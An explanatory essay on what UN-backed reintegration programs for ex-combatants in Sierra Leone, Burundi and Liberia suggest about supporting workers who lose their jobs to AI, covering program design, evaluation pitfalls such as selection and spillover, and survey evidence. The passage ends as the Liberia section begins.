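# What reintegration programs for ex-combatants teach about absorbing mass job loss from AI

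## What reintegration programs for ex-combatants do

When a war ends, thousands of fighters lose their livelihood, their standing and their daily companions at about the same time. Governments usually help them find new ones through disarmament, demobilization and reintegration (DDR), in which officials collect fighters' weapons, discharge them and then support them while they settle into civilian life. The United Nations has backed such programs since the late 1980s, mostly in poor countries coming out of civil war, and the World Bank has helped to pay for many of them. The United States tried something similar on a far larger scale with the GI Bill of 1944, which offered veterans of the Second World War unemployment pay, education and help with buying a home.

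The same problem could arise without a war if AI systems took over the paid work of many occupations within a few years. Large numbers of people would lose their jobs through no fault of their own, and they could not simply move to another firm in the same trade, since that firm would be cutting the same jobs. Forecasters disagree about the size and pace of the loss, but the comparison with returning soldiers came up early. In September 2023 Axios reported that Maria Cantwell, then chair of the US Senate Commerce Committee, was modeling an AI training bill on the GI Bill. She drew a parallel with the fear in wartime Washington that the country would fall into a depression unless Congress provided for veterans. The plan aimed to train at least one million people, many of them through apprenticeships that let them earn while they studied. It was meant more to supply an AI workforce than to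 help people whose work had disappeared, though. An IBM executive also warned that training money does not always produce the skills employers want, a problem that people who run DDR programs have had too.

### One fighter's way through a program

The Integrated DDR Standards, a set of about three dozen UN guidance modules, give the fullest account of how a DDR program should run. According to the United Nations in *The IDDRS*, 27 UN bodies wrote them together and overhauled them between 2017 and 2019. Real programs have often been messier than the guidance, but the modules are useful for understanding what each stage is for.

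A 25-year-old man might enter a program after six years in a rebel group, once his leaders have signed a peace agreement and his commander has put his name on a list of members. He starts with disarmament, which means handing in his rifle. The United Nations' *IDDRS Framework* treats this step as symbolic as well as practical, because it marks the end of his time as a fighter.

The next step is demobilization, which *The UN Approach to DDR* defines as the "formal and controlled discharge" of active combatants. It usually happens in a camp or at a temporary site, and the United Nations' *Demobilization* (2023) sets out the steps. Staff first check that each person really was a fighter. They ask where particular battles took place and who the senior commanders were, and they may want proof that the person can use a weapon. These checks matter because commanders have an incentive to put civilians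 on the lists, or to recruit new members just before the program opens, so that they can reward followers or take a cut of the benefits. A cap on numbers and a cut-off date help to limit this, and a fingerprint record stops people from registering twice.

Once he passes, staff open a case file and he signs a form that sets out the terms. A medical team examines him and checks for trauma and addiction. Then someone interviews him about his schooling, his family, why he joined, what he would like to do and what he can do, including skills from the war such as driving, repair work or logistics. Ex-combatants may take a question about their plans as a promise to pay for them, a risk that people who have run job centers will recognize.

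An ex-combatant leaves demobilization with a photo card certifying that he is a civilian, and with transport or money for it. The card does not name his old group, so that nobody can hold his membership against him. He will need the card to claim any later benefit. According to the UN guidance, he may lose his sense of purpose and his military friends, struggle to earn a living, and find that people at home do not want him back.

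For the first months, an ex-combatant receives reinsertion support, which covers basic needs for up to a year. It may come as cash, vouchers, a kit of tools and seeds, or wages for repairing roads and drains. Ex-combatants tend to sell the kit cheaply if it does not suit the work available nearby. Cash is more flexible, and there is little evidence for the common worry that recipients will spend it on alcohol, but a lot of cash arriving in one small place can raise prices for everyone else. The UN also advises paying it only after people have left the camp, so that it does not look like payment for weapons. Public works keep former comrades together for a while, which softens the break from the armed group.

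The United Nations' *Reintegration* (2022) describes reintegration as a process in which ex-combatants come to live sustainably as civilians in communities of their choice, and calls for at least three years of support. In a typical program, an ex-combatant chooses among going back to school, learning a trade and taking a capital grant of money, tools or stock to start a livelihood. A caseworker is supposed to follow up with him, keep him to his plan and refer him to employers or a clinic. Vocational training is the most popular option, but according to the guidance it will not get him a job unless the program also connects it to job creation or support for small businesses, and someone has first looked at what skills the local economy can use.

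In countries with a UN peacekeeping mission, the mission's budget, to which all member states must contribute, can cover discharge and up to a year of reinsertion. Reintegration depends on national budgets and voluntary contributions from donors. Funding is therefore most secure for the earliest stages, and an ex-combatant's reinsertion pay can easily run out before anyone has paid for his training course.

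Many of a returning fighter's neighbors are as poor as he is, and some were victims of his group. If he gets a grant and they get nothing, they are likely to resent it, and the program may have made his return harder. The United Nations therefore recommends combining help for individuals with help for the communities that receive them, and giving individual help according to need where possible, rather than to everyone with a discharge card. The second recommendation is hard to follow when an armed group has made benefits for its own members a condition of signing a peace agreement.

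### Why states pay, and what counts as success

These programs exist mainly because of that bargaining. Poverty alone would not explain why they start with people who had been carrying weapons. The United Nations treats reintegration as a security problem, because fighters without livelihoods or support networks are a danger to the settlement during the passage from war to peace. *The Evolving Nature of DDR* (2021), a review of practice by the UN Department of Peace Operations, similarly concluded that DDR is primarily a political intervention. Some statistical evidence suggests that the promise itself helps. *Private goods for peace* (2025), a study of how long civil war settlements last, found that agreements lasted longer when they provided for the economic reintegration of ex-combatants, while most general promises of economic development made no difference.

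A program can succeed or fail in at least three ways: whether the country stays at peace, whether the ex-combatant finds a stable living, and whether his family and neighbors accept him. It can succeed in one way and fail in another. A man can be out of work for years and never return to fighting. Another can earn well by smuggling with his old unit, which an income survey would record as a good result. A third may have a farm and a wife, but nobody in the village will speak to him.

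The UN's definition of reintegration has broadened. In 2005 the Secretary-General defined it as the process by which ex-combatants gain civilian status and "sustainable employment and income". A further report in 2011 called the economic side central but not sufficient, and the core sentence of the current definition no longer mentions jobs. The United Nations' *Reintegration as Part of Sustaining Peace* (2022) also extends support to people who leave armed groups while the fighting continues and there is no peace deal to protect. The broader definition is probably truer to what ex-combatants go through, but reintegration defined this way is much harder to measure, and the people in charge of a program can more easily find some respect in which it worked.

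What do the peace deals promise? Earlier datasets mostly recorded whether an agreement mentioned DDR or not, a limitation that Palik, Rivera Celestino and colleagues (2025) set out to fix in *Disarmament, demobilization, and reintegration in peace agreements (1975–2021)*. Using agreements from the same period, Palik (2025), in *Costly Concessions*, read the terms themselves and coded twelve features, grouped by how inclusive, robust, precise and coercive they were. Of 292 peace agreements, only 78 contained all three parts of DDR. Within those 78, the terms varied a great deal:

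| Feature of the DDR terms | Share of the 78 agreements |
|---|---|
| A role for third parties | 62% |
| A national DDR commission | 55% |
| Mention of minors in armed groups | 25% |
| Mention of women in armed groups | 11% |

Eleven percent is eight or nine agreements in almost half a century. Nearly half of the full provisions also don't set up a national commission, so it is unclear who has to deliver the schooling or the grants. Palik's numbers describe only what the agreements promise, and governments can break even precise promises. Still, a group that the negotiators never mention starts at a disadvantage when officials write the eligibility rules.

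### Why a completion rate proves little

Programs generally report what they provided. The United Nations' *Monitoring and Evaluation of DDR* separates outputs, such as the number of people trained, from outcomes, such as the share who have settled into civilian life, and from the wider impact on peace. But its sample indicators for reintegration are mostly outputs, such as the proportion of ex-combatants in training, the average length of courses, satisfaction with the courses, and spending against plan. The list also includes neighbors' opinions, but not ex-combatants' income or whether they have a job.

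Suppose a hypothetical program enrolls 10,000 ex-combatants, 9,000 finish a course, and 6,000 have work a year later. Many of them would have found work anyway, because the war has ended, the roads are open again and people are planting. To measure the program's effect, an evaluator needs a comparison group of similar people who did not receive it. If 55 percent of that group is also working, the program accounts for five percentage points, or about 500 people, who can't be identified from the course completion records.

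The difficulty is the word "similar". Selection is the distortion that arises when people who join a program already differ from those who do not. Imagine that the evaluator simply finds some fighters who never enrolled, and that only 45 percent of them have work. The gap is now 15 points, and it has two parts:

observed gap = effect of the program + gap that would have existed anyway

If participants do fifteen points better than non-participants but the program's true effect is five, the other ten come from who enrolled. Perhaps the participants were younger, or on better terms with a commander who controlled the list. The bias can also make a useful program look worthless. Some fighters "self-demobilize", the UN's term for going home without reporting to anyone, and those with family land to return to have less reason to wait in a camp, so the people outside the program may have been better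 off from the start. Enrollment also leaves out many women, since commanders have often kept them off the lists and others stay away for fear of stigma. Evaluators can adjust for differences they have measured, like age or rank, but can do little about those they haven't, so the most convincing studies use cases where a lottery or an administrative accident decided who got help.

Spillover is a program's effect on people who did not take part. A newly trained mason might hire a cousin or teach a friend. Spillover can also do harm, through the rising prices already mentioned and through crowding out, where an ex-combatant takes a job that another job-seeker would have had. If 300 of the 500 extra jobs in the example would otherwise have gone to neighbors, the program has put 200 more people into work and moved 300 jobs from one person to another. That may be worth its cost if the aim is to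 keep armed men occupied, but it is a much weaker result if the aim is to reduce unemployment. Spillover also distorts the comparison when the two groups live side by side, because help that reaches the comparison group makes the program look less effective, and harm to that group makes it look more effective.

The United Nations acknowledges that there is little robust evidence about what works in DDR, and that lasting results depend on economic development that no program controls. Most of the evidence is qualitative or confined to a few localities. In *DDR Case Studies*, a review for the Institute of Development Studies in Britain, Avis (2024) attributes much of the shortage of robust evidence to a lack of baseline data, or records of people's circumstances before the program began. Without these, nobody can check whether participants and non-participants were similar at the start.

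## Sierra Leone: program participants compared with fighters who stayed outside

The best-known early attempt to compare fighters who went through a DDR program with fighters who did not was made in Sierra Leone. The country's civil war began in March 1991, when the rebel Revolutionary United Front (RUF) crossed the border from Liberia, and ended in 2002. Kilroy (2014), in *Does a more participatory approach to reintegrating ex-combatants lead to better outcomes?*, puts the toll at 50,000 dead and more than two million displaced. The RUF recruited mostly by abduction. Its opponents included the Civil Defense Forces (CDF), militias that men usually joined through relatives, friends or a village leader. This difference mattered after the war because most CDF men had communities that wanted them back.

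### Cash, a course and a box of tools

The program began in 1998, but fighting interrupted it and it did most of its work from 2001. A national commission ran it, UN peacekeepers collected the weapons, and the World Bank managed the donor fund for training. The main study of the program, *Demobilization and Reintegration*, published in 2007 by the political scientists Macartan Humphreys and Jeremy Weinstein, reports that about 76,000 fighters had been processed by 2002. The official tallies in *Disarmament demobilisation and reintegration in Sierra Leone* are a little lower, with 72,490 people disarmed, 71,043 demobilized and 63,545 taking part in reintegration. Kilroy cites an estimated cost of US$45.2 million, or a little over $600 per person. Mohan, in *Sierra Leone*, describes a World Bank credit of US$25 million that paid for some of the reintegration work and for restoring basic services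 in the communities the war had hit hardest.

To enter the program, a fighter had to hand over a weapon or have a commander vouch for him. According to Human Rights Watch's *Problems in the Disarmament Programs in Sierra Leone and Liberia* (2005), he then spent from a few hours to two weeks in a camp, where he took classes in civics and democracy. He left with an identity card and received 300,000 leones, about US$143 at the time. When a training place opened, sometimes after a long wait, he started a course of about six months with a small monthly stipend. He was supposed to receive the tools of his trade at the end.

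Participants could in principle have gone back to school, but few did. In a 2003 survey of ex-combatants, more than 80 percent of trainees were on vocational courses, 9 percent were in formal education, 7 percent were learning to farm and 3 percent had apprenticeships. The trades were mainly carpentry, masonry, tailoring and car repair.

### The survey of 2003

*What the Fighters Say* (Humphreys and Weinstein, 2004) describes a survey of 1,043 ex-combatants in Sierra Leone. Between June and August 2003, teams from a Freetown organization interviewed them by reading out a fixed list of questions in local languages. The teams covered all the factions and most of the country. They also looked for ex-combatants outside the training centers, so the survey includes a comparison group of roughly 136 people, or 13 percent of the sample, who had never entered the program.

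The 2007 article measures reintegration in four ways:

| Outcome | Share of ex-combatants |
|---|---|
| Has broken with the old faction | 86% |
| Is employed | 84% |
| Trusts democratic channels to bring change | 62% |
| Family and neighbors accept him or her | 93% |

These results look good for a country a year out of a civil war, but the four outcomes are surprisingly weakly related. Researchers usually test whether several measures reflect one underlying thing with a reliability score, which runs from about 0, when the measures have nothing in common, to 1. They generally want at least 0.7 before they combine measures into one index, and these four score 0.08. Ex-combatants who had found work were hardly more likely than others to have cut ties with their commanders, and acceptance at home did little to predict faith in elections. At least 62 percent of ex-combatants achieved each outcome,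 but if the outcomes were completely independent, only about 42 percent would have achieved all four.

So it is hard to call a person simply "reintegrated", and a program that improves one outcome may not improve the others. In *Disentangling the Determinants of Successful Demobilization and Reintegration*, Weinstein and Humphreys (2005) estimated that at least 6 percent of fighters, give or take about two points, had severe problems with acceptance, work and politics. That is nearly 5,000 people, whereas fewer than 200 fighters had started the war.

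The main finding is that participants did no better than non-participants on any of the four outcomes, after controlling for other factors that affect a fighter's prospects. Among fighters who had trouble with their neighbors when the war ended, non-participants resolved it sooner.

People who had completed the program were less likely to be employed than people still enrolled, probably because trainees already had an occupation of sorts, with a stipend and somewhere to be every day, and lost it when the course ended. The 84 percent employment figure therefore partly reflects people in training, since 57 percent of those surveyed had not yet finished. About 40 percent had finished, on average six months earlier, and only 42 percent of them said they had found a job since. That figure understates their employment, because many farmed or practiced a craft and did not count it as a job. Elsewhere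 in the questionnaire, only a quarter reported no employment at all.

### How a null result can mislead

In their 2007 article, Humphreys and Weinstein use simple algebra to show how a useful program can appear to have no effect, and they do not conclude that the money achieved nothing.

Suppose there are N fighters and T of them join. Count the benefit to each participant as one unit, and let d be the fraction of that benefit that spills over to each fighter outside the program. For example, a village that has already taken back ten former rebels without trouble may be less afraid of the eleventh. A researcher who compares the two groups sees a gap of only 1 − d per person, because the people outside have gained something too. Multiplied by the number of participants, that gives

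what the comparison finds = T(1 − d)

whereas the program has really delivered a full unit to each participant and a fraction d to everyone else:

true total = T + (N − T)d

With N = 100, T = 90 and d = 0.5, the comparison gives 45 units of benefit, but the true total is 95. The table extends the article's example to other values of d.

| Spillover (d) | What the comparison finds | True total |
|---|---|---|
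| 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 95 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| −0.5 | 135 | 85 |

A larger spillover increases the program's total benefit but makes it look less effective when participants are compared with nonparticipants. At d = 1 everybody benefits equally, so the comparison shows no effect. The last row shows crowding out, where the comparison overstates the program's benefit. Anyone evaluating a retraining scheme that nearly every displaced worker had joined would face the same problem, since the few left outside would be living among the people it had helped.

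If the program's benefits spilled over to nonparticipants in Sierra Leone, fighters outside the program should have done better where more of their neighbors had been through it. Weinstein and Humphreys examined spillover as an explanation and found little or no support for it. I think their analysis addresses spillover between neighbors fairly well, but it can't address a benefit that reached the whole country. If the program helped to end the war, for example, fighters who never enrolled gained as much from peace as those who did, and the survey can't detect that benefit.

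The World Bank's final evaluation, Creative Associates International's *Sierra Leone Evaluation of the Disarmament, Demobilization and Reintegration Process* (2004), concluded that such a process could not by itself create the political will to end the war, but was a necessary part of achieving and keeping peace. That may be right, but one country's experience can't establish it, because we can't observe what would have happened in Sierra Leone without a program. Humphreys and Weinstein pointed out that the RUF had lost decisively and that the country was tired of fighting, which might have been enough to bring peace without one.

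Selection is harder to pin down because it could have biased the result in either direction. Humphreys and Weinstein asked people why they had not joined. Nearly three-quarters of the CDF men outside the program had no gun to hand in, and more than 40 percent of the army's non-participants had gone back into the army. The soldiers' wages would make non-participants look better off and the program look worse. Most of the men without guns, however, had not chosen to stay out, and if commanders decided who got a weapon to hand in, these men were probably the least well connected. That should have made the program look better than it was, but the researchers still found no benefit. They also considered whether the program had taken in the fighters likely to find civilian life hardest, and again found little or no support for the idea. But they could adjust only for what the survey had measured.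 In 2004 they had written that only random assignment would settle the question, and a delay in paying benefits in Burundi later gave other researchers something close to it.

The teams held interviews at training programs and community centers, and they struggled to reach remote areas, especially in the east. They partly made up for this by seeking out people the program had missed, including women, but they could not interview anyone who had left the country to fight again. Human Rights Watch reports that up to 2,000 of the disarmed fighters are thought to have joined new wars in Liberia and Côte d'Ivoire. That is under 3 percent of the total, too few to change the averages much, but they are the people the program most needed to keep.

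The small comparison group is another reason for caution. With 84 percent of people in work and about 136 people outside the program, chance alone could shift the employment gap by six or seven points in either direction, so a real gain of five points could easily have gone unnoticed. The survey is good evidence against a large benefit to individual participants but much weaker evidence against a modest one.

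### Who struggled

The program seemed to make little difference to who did well, but the conduct of a fighter's unit affected acceptance at home. Weinstein and Humphreys found that people whose units had treated civilians worst had the most trouble with their families and neighbors, even when compared with members of the same faction. They found weaker evidence that returning was harder in places that had suffered more abuse.

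Close to 75 percent of CDF fighters returned to the communities they had come from, compared with 34 percent of RUF fighters, again reflecting the factions' different origins. Sixteen percent of RUF fighters had trouble gaining acceptance from their own families. In the whole sample, 13 percent had difficulty with neighbors when the war ended, but only 5 percent still did by the summer of 2003. People the factions had abducted were especially likely to see relations improve.

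Women and young people did not find it much harder to gain acceptance, contrary to what many aid workers expected. But women were less likely than men to find a job after training. They also made up only 6.5 percent of those the program demobilized, according to figures Kilroy cites. Many women had no gun or did not think of themselves as combatants, so the official lists are weak evidence of how women in general got on.

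The 2007 article found that more educated fighters had greater difficulty with both work and democratic politics, as did wealthier ones. Education usually helps people find jobs, but here it may have raised hopes that the postwar economy couldn't meet. Someone who had finished secondary school had little to gain from a six-month course in masonry, and there were few salaried posts for clerks or teachers in a country whose government had barely functioned for a decade. The war had also encouraged such hopes. Unprompted, 17 percent of RUF fighters mentioned that the group had promised them an education, in some cases a scholarship abroad. The survey can't separate these explanations. But if AI takes office work first, the people it displaces will resemble this educated minority more than the average fighter, and short courses in manual trades could suit them just as badly.

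### Late tools and too many carpenters

Based on the record of the training, a simpler reason for the null result may be that much of the help arrived late, went to someone else, or prepared people for jobs that didn't exist.

Stipends came two months late on average. One man told the survey team that he was in his seventh month of attending from 7:45 to 4:30 and had received nothing. Almost everyone expected a toolkit, and 71 percent had not yet received one, though many of them were still on their courses. Without tools, a newly trained carpenter could not take even small jobs. Quality also varied by provider. Kilroy notes that some providers were local organizations that knew their communities, while others were newly created and had little experience.

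Ex-combatants still rated the program well. In the 2003 survey, 63 percent rated their course as excellent or good, and 87 percent rated the trainers that way. More than 90 percent believed that local employers needed the skills they had learned. These answers came from closed questions, and the same people complained at length when they could speak freely. Even in the closed questions, only 43 percent agreed that the training was responsible for the job they had. Among the completers who had found work, 74 percent said that it was directly related to their training, so many people may have worked in the trade they had learned and still thought they would have found a job without the course.

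When participants were asked what they would change, 54 percent wanted more help finding a job afterwards, 47 percent wanted longer training, and only 15 percent asked for larger allowances. A quarter of those who finished the program but had no job said they did not know where to look for one, a problem that a fairly cheap placement service might have eased.

Commanders were the other weak point. The peacekeepers wanted guns off the streets before the camps were ready, so they let commanders collect the weapons, which gave commanders control over who could enroll. According to Human Rights Watch, some sold places to friends and relatives who had never fought, and others demanded a share of each man's cash. One CDF veteran of seven years said his commanders kept him out, while a cousin who had never fought got a card by promising to hand over 100,000 leones, and then trained as a mason. The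 veteran went to fight in Liberia. Another man found that somebody had already used his identity number to enroll in the computer course he had signed up for. The capital had a complaints bureau, but none of the people interviewed had heard of it.

It is hard to know how common this was. Human Rights Watch interviewed men who had gone on to fight in other wars, most of whom reported bad experiences with the program. In the 2003 survey, few ex-combatants said they had given any of their cash to their faction, though some may have been unwilling to admit it or may have thought of a payment to a commander as a personal gift. Kilroy's interviews between 2007 and 2010 suggest it was more common. His questions did not mention corruption, but when he asked ex-combatants in Sierra Leone and Liberia what they would avoid if they ran such a program themselves, they most often named corruption and theft,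 followed by false promises.

Kilroy also found that people who had received accurate information, or whose opinions the organizers had asked for, tended to have worked more days in the past month. Consulting people costs little, so the result is appealing, but he surveyed only 32 ex-combatants in Sierra Leone, whom he found through introductions, and people who are doing well may remember a program more kindly.

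Even if the program had been punctual and honest, its graduates would have needed customers. Several ex-combatants told Human Rights Watch that the courses had trained far more carpenters, mechanics and tailors than the towns could employ. Nobody seems to have counted how many established carpenters lost business to the newcomers, so these losses may have been considerable without appearing in any of the results. Francis Kai-Kai, who directed the program, admitted that there was "no economy to talk about" when the ex-combatants were training. The commission had hoped that demand for masons, carpenters and tailors would grow as the country recovered, and that people could help rebuild their own villages in the meantime.

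For some ex-combatants the recovery was too slow. One former RUF fighter, who was 19 when Human Rights Watch interviewed him, disarmed in the town of Bo in 2001, finished a six-month carpentry course and received his tools. He then looked for work for about seven months, but the town was already full of carpentry workshops. He went to fight in Liberia after he ran into his former general in the street and she told him that anyone willing to go would get $200.

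## Burundi: a year's delay in benefits as a natural experiment

In Burundi, an administrative accident came fairly close to assigning benefits at random. In 2006 a contractor had a dispute with the national DDR commission, and many ex-combatants in one of the program's three regions waited about a year for help that the other two regions were already getting. Three researchers had begun a survey before the dispute was settled.

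The civil war began in October 1993, after soldiers in an army dominated by the Tutsi minority killed the newly elected president, who came from the Hutu majority. About 300,000 people died, in a country of six to eight million. The largest Hutu rebel group, the CNDD-FDD, accepted a ceasefire in 2003 and won the 2005 elections outright, so most ex-rebels came home to a government run by their own side. In the doctoral thesis *Microdynamics of War-to-Peace Transitions*, which contains an early version of the main study, Samii (2011) warns that this probably made reintegration easier than in Sierra Leone, where the former rebels' party won barely 2 percent of the vote.

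### Cash first, then a cow or a kiosk

By mid-2007 the program had taken in about 23,000 people, some 14,000 of them former rebels and most of the rest soldiers from the old army. Adults spent eight days in a demobilization center and left with nine months' pay in cash. They were due three more payments of three months' pay each, at three-month intervals. The total rose with rank, but everyone was supposed to get at least 566,000 Burundian francs (FBu), or about US$515. An average rural adult consumed about FBu 190,000 a year, according to *Buying Peace* (D'Aoust, Sterck and Verwimp, 2013), so the minimum was worth about three years of consumption.

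The second part came in kind and was worth up to FBu 600,000. Ex-combatants could go back to school, take a vocational course of up to a year, or choose "income-generating activities", which meant some business advice and the goods to get started. The goods might be a cow, a motorbike to use as a taxi, or materials for a kiosk and drinks to sell in it. Of the roughly 13,000 people in line for this part by 2007, 96 percent chose the business option and under 4 percent chose vocational training. The Burundi evidence is therefore mainly about capital grants, whereas most participants in Sierra Leone had learned a trade.

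Early results in the countryside were good. Uvin (2007), in *Ex-combatants in Burundi*, interviewed 63 ex-combatants, including ten adults who had gone through the program and returned to the northern province of Ngozi. Nine were in the best-off of three economic groups. They had used their cash to buy land, goats, bicycles or stock for a shop, mostly before the second part arrived, and Uvin saw no reason to think they had been richer to begin with. The tenth had spent the money on his parents and drink. Uvin expected worse results in the cities.

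### The region that had to wait

In 2006, when many people were about to become eligible for the second part, the program replaced a loose group of local charities with three big contractors, each covering one region. PADCO took the southwest, Twitezimbere the north and Africare the center. Samii reports that officials had doubted whether Africare was ready, but donors wanted international organizations. Africare had barely set up by the end of the year, and the contract dispute that followed lasted until August 2007. The other two contractors had been delivering since late 2006.

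Interviewers surveyed ex-combatants in June and July 2007. *Reintegrating Rebels into Civilian Life* (Gilligan, Mvukiyehe and Samii, 2013) uses those in the central region as a comparison group for those in the other two regions. A man's ambition or standing with his commander did not affect which contractor covered his home district, and he had registered his address before the delay began. Nearly everyone in all three regions had received at least the first cash payment, so the comparison isolates the effect of the second part of the package.

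The regions still differed in other ways, so the researchers matched similar men across them. Their sample had 110 former rebels in the center and 261 elsewhere, all men and all outside the capital. For each man in the center, a computer program picked the man elsewhere most like him in age, schooling, family wealth before the war, rank, time in the armed group and the violence his home district had suffered, among other things. Gilligan and colleagues' slides list 17 such traits, while the thesis lists 14. One man could be matched to several others, and only 63 to 75 of the 261 ended up in the comparison.

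There was one more complication. Some 47 percent of the center's ex-combatants had already received their goods from the old charities before Africare took over, and the survey could not tell which ones. The delay had therefore affected only 53 percent of the group that was supposed to be waiting, which shrinks any difference between the regions. The correction is to divide:

effect of the delay = observed gap ÷ 0.53

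The study reports most of its results as a range, with the uncorrected figure at the low end and the corrected one at the high end. For example, the uncorrected estimate is that men in the center earned on average about FBu 7,050 a month less than their matches, and the corrected estimate is FBu 13,300 less.

The main results in Samii's version were as follows:

| Outcome | Region still waiting | Matched men elsewhere |
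|---|---|---|
| Income below the poverty line | about 60% | 25–40% (estimated) |
| Skilled manual work | 0% | 7–9% |
| Says civilian life is better than a fighter's life | 71% | 81% |
| Very satisfied with the peace accords | 68% | 68% |
| Would give the government more time | 90% | 82% |

Access to the package cut poverty by 20 to 35 percentage points, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in fifty. The evidence for the other differences is weaker. The gap in skilled work was of similar size before and after matching, but with so few men left in the comparison, a gap that large would arise by chance almost one time in four. Most of the men farmed whether they had the package or not.

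The income gains were also uneven. The poorest fifth were about equally poor in both groups, while the gap was widest just above them and narrowed at higher incomes. The median man in the center earned about FBu 10,000 a month, and Samii estimates that he would have earned between 15,500 and 23,000 without the delay. At that rate, the extra income would take four to nine years to equal the cost of the goods, assuming the gain lasted that long.

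The program's planners expected that making ex-combatants better off would also make them more attached to the new political order, but the survey provides little evidence of this. Access to the goods made no difference to satisfaction with the peace accords. Men who had access were, if anything, less patient with the government, though this could easily be chance. Gilligan and colleagues had no data on crime or violence, so the study can't rule out an effect on either.

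### How far to trust the result

Gilligan and colleagues suspect that the earlier study of Sierra Leone found no benefit because selection hid a real one. That is plausible, but the programs also differed: Sierra Leone's mostly taught trades, while Burundi's mostly handed out capital. We can't tell from these two studies alone whether their results differ because of the methods or the programs.

The Burundi study has weaknesses, most of which Samii lists. The dispute affected a whole region at once, so any other peculiarity of the center in 2007 that the matching missed would look like an effect of the program. The men outside the center had received their goods at most nine months before the survey, and some of those goods were crates of drinks for resale, so part of the extra income may just have come from selling what the program had given them. A later survey could not have settled this,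 because Africare began delivering soon afterwards and the comparison group disappeared.

The setting of the interviews may also have affected the men's answers. Program staff brought them to the program's provincial offices, and the researchers think many thought the interview was an official requirement, so a man still waiting for his cow had some reason to describe himself as poor.

Strictly, the study measures the difference between having a working program and being promised one. Part of that difference may be harm caused by the wait, since someone who expects a kiosk next month may well put off other work or borrow against it. In *Buying Peace*, D'Aoust and colleagues describe the delay as a source of conflict between ex-combatants and the administration. Some contracts in the center did not start until March 2008, and at the end of that year 15 percent of the people in the program's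 first wave had still not received the second part of their benefits. By then, many of them had spent the cash meant to support them until it arrived.

### A boom that ended with the money

Because Gilligan and colleagues interviewed only ex-combatants for this study, they could not show what the payments did for other villagers. D'Aoust, Sterck and Verwimp (2018) studied whole villages in *Who Benefited from Burundi's Demobilization Program?*, using surveys of the same households in 2006 and 2010 and the official registers of ex-combatants. Cash was paid in two waves, at times that suited the study. Most people in the first wave, which included the CNDD-FDD, had their money before the 2006 survey. The FNL, a Hutu group that fought on until 2009, received its cash shortly before the 2010 survey and had hardly begun to receive goods.

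The FNL households that got cash consumed more, spent more on things other than food and invested more. Their neighbors also did better, in proportion to the number of FNL fighters who had returned. In the earlier version of the study, one more returning fighter per 1,000 inhabitants was associated with about 1 percent more consumption among the other households, and the average village area had three per 1,000. For the first wave, however, consumption fell between 2006 and 2010, both in the households that had received cash and in their villages. D'Aoust and colleagues conclude that both the direct gain and the spillover had vanished.

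The earlier version also gives average consumption per adult over two weeks, in francs at 2010 prices:

| Household | 2006 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| First-wave ex-combatant who received cash | 21,871 | 6,613 |
| First-wave returnee who received none | 17,051 | 14,927 |
| Civilian | 16,077 | 14,422 |

If these figures are right, the recipients ended up at less than half the level of their neighbors. But the top row covers only six to fourteen households, depending on how strictly the researchers checked people's claims against the registers, and a couple of bad harvests or hospital bills could account for much of the gap. The village results are more reliable because they draw on nearly a thousand households. But areas with many FNL fighters were already following a slightly different trend before any cash arrived, judging by how many animals and mosquito nets people owned.

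Why should a neighbor who received nothing gain at all, and why only for a while? *Buying Peace* answers with a model of a farming village that sells its crops either locally or to traders from the city. The price of local crops depends on how much cash people have:

local price = (2 − s) × m ÷ ((s + g) × f)

Here m is the average cash a household holds, f is its harvest, s is the share of money it saves and g is its taste for goods from outside, such as beer or mobile phones. Doubling the cash doubles the price, but only within limits that traders set. Suppose a sack of beans sells for 100 in the city and costs 20 to transport. No farmer will sell it locally for less than 80, because a trader will pay that much, and no villager will pay more than 120, because a trader will deliver a sack for that price.

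The village is normally short of cash, and the price is 80. When the ex-combatants come home with their money and start buying food and clothes, the price rises, and every farmer with a sack to sell earns more, whether or not he fought. But some cash leaves the village each time somebody buys a phone or a crate of beer. Once the payments stop, nothing replaces that cash, and the price falls back to 80.

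In the model, the price stays at its floor and neighbors gain nothing if only a few people receive grants or the grants are small. A lasting gain has to come from what people build with the money. Among 31 ex-combatants and wartime supporters who described their spending, more than half had bought land, nearly half had bought food and drink, and 23 percent had put money into a small shop. Land is an investment for the buyer, but the seller has less of it afterwards and may spend the proceeds. The model also assumes every household has crops to sell, but landless people who buy all their food would lose from the higher prices.

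The same reasoning would apply to income support for displaced workers, except that the Burundian grants added to what villagers already earned. In a town that had lost a large share of its office jobs, support payments would replace wages, so they would keep local shops open without causing a boom, and the shops would lose business when the payments ended.

The two Burundi studies disagree less than they seem to. One surveyed people within nine months of receiving goods, and the other surveyed the first wave two to four years after most of those goods had arrived. A shop that opened with free stock could be doing well at the first survey and have closed by the second.

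### Twenty years on

More recently, Niyonzima, Taylor and Simbarakiye (2025) of the human rights organization Impunity Watch reported on research conducted in 2023 and 2024 with 68 people in four provinces, including 20 ex-combatants. Most of the ex-combatants were living precariously. Many still thought of themselves as fighters and were waiting for what they felt the program had promised them. One could not understand how "a person who has fought for his country finds himself in precarity."

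Twenty interviews can't show how the typical participant fared, and most Burundians are poor whether they fought or not. Impunity Watch also has its own counseling project for ex-combatants to recommend. But its account is relevant to the program's records, because the 100 people who joined that project said they had never had psychological support before, while according to Samii, counseling was available to all ex-combatants through offices in nearly every province.

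Women in the villages told the researchers they were still afraid of the ex-combatants. Hardly anyone had prepared communities for the fighters' return. Returns went noticeably better in the few places where local leaders had done so on their own initiative. Niyonzima and colleagues credit communities with most of what success there was.

They also warn that politicians can draw poor and disappointed ex-combatants back into violence, especially around elections. Much earlier, Uvin talked to 21 fighters who had quit before the official demobilization, often after five to eight years at war, and who therefore got no cash or goods from the program. Most said somebody had tried to recruit them in the previous few weeks.

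## Liberia: a randomized trial of farm training and capital

In Liberia, the researchers Christopher Blattman and Jeannie Annan deliberately set up a comparison group, whereas the one in Burundi existed only because of a contract dispute. They worked with Action on Armed Violence, a charity whose farm training program for high-risk men had far more applicants than places. They assigned the places by lottery, so selection should not distort the results.

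### Why men were still mining illegally

Liberia's two civil wars, from 1989 to 1996 and from 1999 to 2003, killed nearly a tenth of its 3.5 million people. Afterwards a national program gave cash and training vouchers to tens of thousands of fighters. Yet in 2008 the government and the UN estimated that about 9,000 ex-fighters still lived in remote "hotspots", where they dug for gold and diamonds, cut timber or tapped rubber without permission. These figures come from an early draft of the study, Blattman and Annan's *Can employment reduce lawlessness and rebellion?* (2014), which adds that many people considered the program's training a failure. *Reintegrating and Employing High Risk Youth in Liberia* (Blattman and Annan, 2011) reports that the program served many thousands of young people badly or not at all, and that these were often the hard core of the armed groups.

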